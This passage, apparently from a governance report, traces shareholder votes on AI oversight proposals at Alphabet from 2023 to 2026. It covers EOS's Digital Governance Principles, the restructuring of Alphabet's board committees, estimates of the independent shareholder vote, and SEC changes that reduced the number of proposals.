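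It received 7.4% support, according to *Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, part of a record of shareholder proposals kept by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI). The misinformation proposal asked for an annual report on the risks to Alphabet's business and to public welfare from the company's role in spreading false information. PRI records 17.6% support for that proposal and 31.3% for the one on equal voting.

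Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024), a press release from a nonprofit that campaigns on technology companies, puts support for the misinformation proposal at 45.7% of the independent vote. For both percentages to be right, independent shareholders must have cast about 38.5% of the votes (17.61 ÷ 45.7). Applying the same share to the other proposals, and again assuming that every insider voted against them, gives these estimates:

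| 2024 proposal | Official support | Estimated independent support |
|---|---|---|
| Equal voting rights | 31.3% | 81% |
| Report on misinformation from generative AI | 17.6% | 46% |
| AI oversight in the committee charter | 7.4% | 19% |

About four-fifths of the independent vote went against the oversight proposal, so it would have failed even without the founders' votes. The results in 2023 had been similar. Proposals for disclosure on algorithms, advertising and YouTube received 17% to 18% support, while the proposed review of the Audit and Compliance Committee received 8.4%. Investors seem to have been more willing to ask Alphabet for information than to interfere with how its board divided its work. In 2020, however, a proposal for a human rights committee won about 45% of the independent vote. The longer charter that followed may have persuaded some investors that the board was already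 dealing with the issue.

It is unclear how EOS advised its clients on the three AI proposals. It probably supported at least some of them, since its client had backed similar ones in 2023 and the Hostplus review lists digital rights and AI among the topics EOS planned to do more on.

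## 2025 and 2026: AI oversight returns to the ballot

In October 2025 Alphabet removed civil and human rights from its audit committee's charter, five years after adding them. The charter had not covered AI. In 2026 a group of investors put forward a shareholder proposal to add AI oversight to the charter. It received about half the support that a similar proposal had received in 2024.

### EOS's Digital Governance Principles

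EOS became more specific about boards in April 2025, when it issued its Digital Governance Principles. The document, Federated Hermes' *Governance Principles*, also deals with energy use, child safety and jobs. Its main requests on oversight are:

- Boards should include directors who understand new technologies and their regulation well enough to challenge managers.
- Companies could set up a technology ethics committee with a director as its chair.
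- Independent third parties should audit AI systems, and the board should review reports based on clear metrics.
- Companies should establish "no-go areas", meaning technologies and uses that they consider unethical or too risky.

Alphabet could claim to meet some of this already. Its founders and chair are computer scientists. In its 2026 proxy statement, Alphabet refers to outside evaluators of its models, such as Apollo Research, and to internal committees on AI risk that "include members of Google's senior management and our Board". But Sundar Pichai is both Google's chief executive and a director, so that description could be accurate even if no independent director sat on those committees. An evaluator that tests a model before release also does less than an auditor who checks how the company runs its AI systems.

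### Google drops its pledges

Google's AI Principles of 2018 ruled out certain uses of AI, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed these pledges in February 2025, two months before EOS asked companies to commit to no-go areas of this kind. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE) is a Canadian organisation that engages with companies for investors. Its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a public appeal for shareholders' votes, calls the revision a "consequential rollback" of Google's commitment to human rights. In its replies to the AI proposals on the 2026 ballot, Alphabet told shareholders that its principles dated from 2018 and still guided its work, but did not mention the pledges it had removed.

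EOS does not appear to have responded in public, although it had spent seven years asking Google to show how it applied these principles. The April 2025 document lists recent developments up to the Stargate infrastructure project, announced that January, but does not list Google's revision. EOS's examples of no-go areas are AI tools that pass as human, unlabelled deepfakes and, possibly, real-time facial recognition in public places. They do not include weapons. The document also cites Alphabet as an example of good practice for publishing data on governments' requests to restrict content and for assessing the risks of its AI products by scale, severity and likelihood. EOS may have objected in private, but its principles do not mention that Google had just abandoned some of its own red lines.

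### The 2025 meeting

EOS recommended support for a proposal at Alphabet's 6 June 2025 meeting that called for a report on child safety, according to *Proposals fall as shareholders adjust to market sea-change* (Adeniyi-Jones and Barnes, 2025). EOS wanted figures that would show whether Alphabet's protections worked, such as the number of underage users it detected in a given period. It also wanted Alphabet to look beyond exploitation to mental health and device addiction. EOS had asked for better child safety practices in its 2022 letter. Three years later, it saw "steps in the right direction" but still could not measure their effect.

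Adeniyi-Jones and Barnes do not discuss the Alphabet proposals on AI training data and targeted advertising. The training data proposal received 12.3% of the vote in 2025. EOS probably favoured it, given that EOS reported supporting a similar proposal at Meta a year later.

EOS's advice on Alphabet's directors that year is also unclear, though its guidelines gave it at least two grounds for opposing some of them. Alphabet had no sunset provision, and by 2025 five of its directors had served together for over 20 years. EOS generally recommends opposing relevant directors when three or more have served together that long.

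### Who oversees AI now

The change to the charter followed another lawsuit, in which shareholders sued Alphabet's directors on the company's behalf, alleging that they had allowed anticompetitive conduct in search, advertising and the Google Play app store. In a mid-2025 settlement, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to divide the audit committee's work between two committees. This is a familiar response to legal trouble. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight* gives the example of McKesson, a medical supplier that created a compliance committee while under scrutiny for its role in the opioid epidemic.

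The board adopted both new charters on 22 October 2025, and the versions on Alphabet's website still carry that date. The table draws on the charters and the 2026 proxy statement.

| Body | Responsibilities most relevant to AI | Members | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | AI strategy and risk, including human rights; data privacy | Ten directors, seven of them independent | – |
| Risk and Compliance Committee | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks; compliance; AI "as needed" | Roger Ferguson (chair), Marty Chávez, Robin Washington | 1 |
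| Audit Committee | Financial reporting; reliability and capacity of infrastructure | The same three | 13 |
| Compensation committee | AI talent | Robin Washington (chair), John Doerr, Ram Shriram | 5 |

Neither Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* nor the charter of its new *Risk and Compliance Committee* contains the words "artificial intelligence" or "human rights". The closest wording in the second charter requires the committee to review risks from the company's positions on "social or political issues significant to the Company's operations".

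That charter also excludes any risk that the full board oversees directly from the committee's responsibilities. Alphabet says the full board oversees AI, so on a strict reading the risk committee has no duty to do so, even though the board told shareholders that the committee helps "as needed". An investor who follows EOS's method and looks for the responsible director in the charters would therefore struggle to choose between Ferguson, who chairs the risk committee, and John Hennessy, who chairs the board.

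In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Hennessy presented the new committee as a sign of the board's "commitment to robust oversight" and did not mention the lawsuit. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, the data vendor's analysis, says the 2026 proposal on AI oversight led the company to create the committee before the vote. The dates rule this out, because Alphabet had already agreed to the committee in the settlement, and the investors who wrote the proposal were objecting to the October changes.

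### The case for a written mandate

SHARE filed the proposal on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan, with the US fund manager Parnassus Investments and Denmark's PFA Pension. They wanted the audit committee's charter to include oversight of responsible AI development and of AI risks to human rights. The committee would review how Alphabet carried out its AI policies and discuss significant matters with the full board.

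The filers' central concern was accountability. They argued that if several bodies each oversee part of AI and no charter assigns all of it, shareholders cannot tell whether anyone monitors the risks regularly or how a serious problem would reach the board. SHARE acknowledged that the board's reply to the proposal had clarified the division of work, but argued that such a reply does not replace a lasting written duty. Google's revision of its AI Principles made the concern more concrete, because investors could not tell whether the board had known about the change.

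They also argued that Alphabet was behind its peers. SHARE (2026) lists Accenture, Meta, Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast as companies that have given a board committee responsibility for AI. In its appeal for votes, SHARE cites a survey by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, which found that 63% of companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, had assigned AI oversight to a specific committee. Almost half of the US investors surveyed wanted this responsibility written into a charter or similar document. These figures show that the request was ordinary, but they do not measure whether companies with such charters cause less harm.

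A written duty makes it easier to hold a director responsible after a failure, but there is much less evidence that it prevents failures, and Alphabet's own history is a reason to doubt that it does. SHARE points to expensive failures such as a $1.375 billion privacy settlement with Texas in 2025 and a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations. Most of the examples are about privacy or competition, and several of the cases concluded while the audit committee still had human rights and compliance in its charter. The 2020 lawsuit settlement had made compliance an explicit duty of that committee, yet five years later Alphabet was settling another suit over compliance.

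### The board's reply

The board argued that AI affects almost everything Alphabet does, so the whole board should oversee it. It said that broad charters let committees be "nimble and flexible" as new risks emerge, and that its directors had enough technical experience not to need detailed instructions. The board also pointed to its annual report on responsible AI and to model cards, which describe how a model works and how it performed in tests.

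The proposal would still have let the full board discuss AI strategy, since the committee would have reported to it. That discussion is reasonable because AI strategy is hard to separate from Alphabet's strategy as a whole. But under full-board oversight, three of the ten directors responsible for checking the company's AI are Page and Brin, who founded the company, and Pichai, who runs it. A committee would avoid this weakness, as only independent directors sit on the audit and risk committees.

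The reports and model cards help investors judge Alphabet's products and management, but are less useful for judging what its directors do, which was the question the filers raised.

### The vote, and EOS's difficulty with it

Shareholders rejected the proposal on 5 June 2026, with 461 million votes for and 11.86 billion against. The table gives official support, taken from the vendor's analysis, and an estimate of the independent vote, which again assumes that every insider voted with the board.

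| 2026 shareholder proposal | Official support | Estimated independent support |
|---|---|---|
| Equal voting rights | 31.1% | 82% |
| Report on AI training data | 12.2% | 32% |
| Report on misinformation from generative AI | 9.3% | 25% |
| Climate goals and energy demand from AI | 7.3% | 19% |
| Report on data privacy governance | 6.0% | 16% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 10% |

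A similar proposal won 7.4% in 2024. *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024) set out its proponents' argument that AI was important enough to be in the charter alongside human rights. By 2026 the charter no longer covered human rights either, which widened the gap in oversight, yet support had halved. The new risk committee may have satisfied some investors, but a broader decline in investor support probably explains more of the fall, because the vote for the misinformation proposal dropped by almost the same proportion, from 17.6% to 9.3%.

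How EOS's clients voted on the proposal is unclear. In EOS's review of the season, Barnes and El Moufti (2026) discuss AI proposals at Meta, Walmart, IBM and several Canadian banks but not this one. EOS's policies could support a vote either way. EOS wants clear lines of accountability for AI, and it states in its voting guidelines that companies with board-level oversight of human rights may manage human rights risks better. But under the same guidelines, EOS thinks an audit committee should have to deal only with financial reporting risks, because of the heavy workload under Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 US law on company accounts. If a board gives its audit committee other work, such as social risks or data privacy, EOS may challenge the arrangement and even oppose the committee's members.

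EOS made the same objection at Alphabet in 2019, and it counts against the 2026 proposal. Alphabet did part of what EOS wanted when it moved compliance out of the audit committee. The benefit is limited because the same three directors sit on both committees and Ferguson chairs both, so their total workload has probably not fallen.

Writing AI and human rights into the risk committee's charter would have fitted all of EOS's policies. Nobody put that on the ballot.

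### Energy, human rights and directors

EOS did support the proposal on climate goals and AI's energy demand. Barnes and El Moufti report that EOS reviewed similar proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta and concluded that all three companies could disclose more about how they would meet their environmental goals as their data centres grew. Support for the proposal at Alphabet fell from 8.2% in 2025 to 7.3%.

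Alphabet and several other technology companies received proposals about human rights in high-risk regions, which EOS decided on case by case. It considered some too prescriptive or of little financial relevance, but Barnes and El Moufti do not report its decision on Alphabet. EOS also applied its policy of opposing directors over human rights at 15 companies in the first half of 2026. Barnes and El Moufti name five of them, including Meta and Amazon but not Alphabet.

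All ten of Alphabet's directors won re-election. These are the results for the seven independent ones:

| Director | Committee roles | Support in 2025 | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Hennessy | Governance (chair) | 83.4% | 85.0% |
| Frances Arnold | Governance | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| John Doerr | Compensation | 85.2% | 91.8% |
| Robin Washington | Compensation (chair), audit, risk | 88.6% | 94.6% |
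| Ram Shriram | Compensation | 88.8% | 95.1% |
| Roger Ferguson | Audit (chair), risk (chair) | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Marty Chávez | Audit, risk | 99.3% | 98.9% |

Support for each compensation committee member rose by about six percentage points, probably because shareholders could vote on executive pay itself in 2026. The results show little sign of anger over AI or human rights. Ferguson chaired the committee that lost its human rights mandate and would be an obvious director to blame, but he kept almost all his support. Hennessy had the most votes against him, about 39% of the independent vote by the same estimate. He chairs the governance committee, so unequal voting rights are a likelier reason than AI.

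### From "recommended" to "indicated"

EOS's own views have become harder to discern from its reports. In 2025, Adeniyi-Jones and Barnes wrote that "we recommended" a vote. A year later, Barnes and El Moufti wrote that clients' policies "indicated" or "prompted" one. EOS similarly told HESTA, an Australian pension fund, in its *Voting Report* (2026) that "we implemented your vote policy" at 2,054 meetings.

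The new wording leaves the decision to the client, who already formally held it. Barnes and El Moufti do not explain the change, but legal caution is a plausible reason. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to increase their scrutiny of proxy advisers, including Institutional Shareholder Services, whose research EOS uses. EOS had already said in its 2025 guidelines that it would not apply them where doing so might look like an attempt to influence control of a company.

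EOS's judgment still seems to matter a good deal. It assessed AI proposals against its own Digital Governance Principles and opposed one at IBM partly because of what it had learned in past conversations with the company. A client's policy may set the general direction, but EOS still has to decide whether IBM's existing practices are good enough.

### Fewer proposals

EOS dealt with 473 US shareholder proposals in the first half of 2025 and 404 in the first half of 2026. At Alphabet, the number fell from 13, including one raised at the meeting itself, to 10.

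Changes at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals. In February 2025 its staff withdrew guidance that had helped proposals on broad social issues stay on the ballot. That November they stopped ruling on most disputes over exclusion for the coming season, so a company could usually leave out a proposal if it judged that it had a reasonable legal basis. Investors who feared exclusion had more reason to negotiate or withdraw their proposals. Adeniyi-Jones and Barnes also blame a shortage of resources among investors who co-file proposals.

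The proposal on AI oversight received 3.7% support, below the 5% minimum in the older rule on repeat proposals, so Alphabet can also keep substantially the same request off its ballot for about three years.
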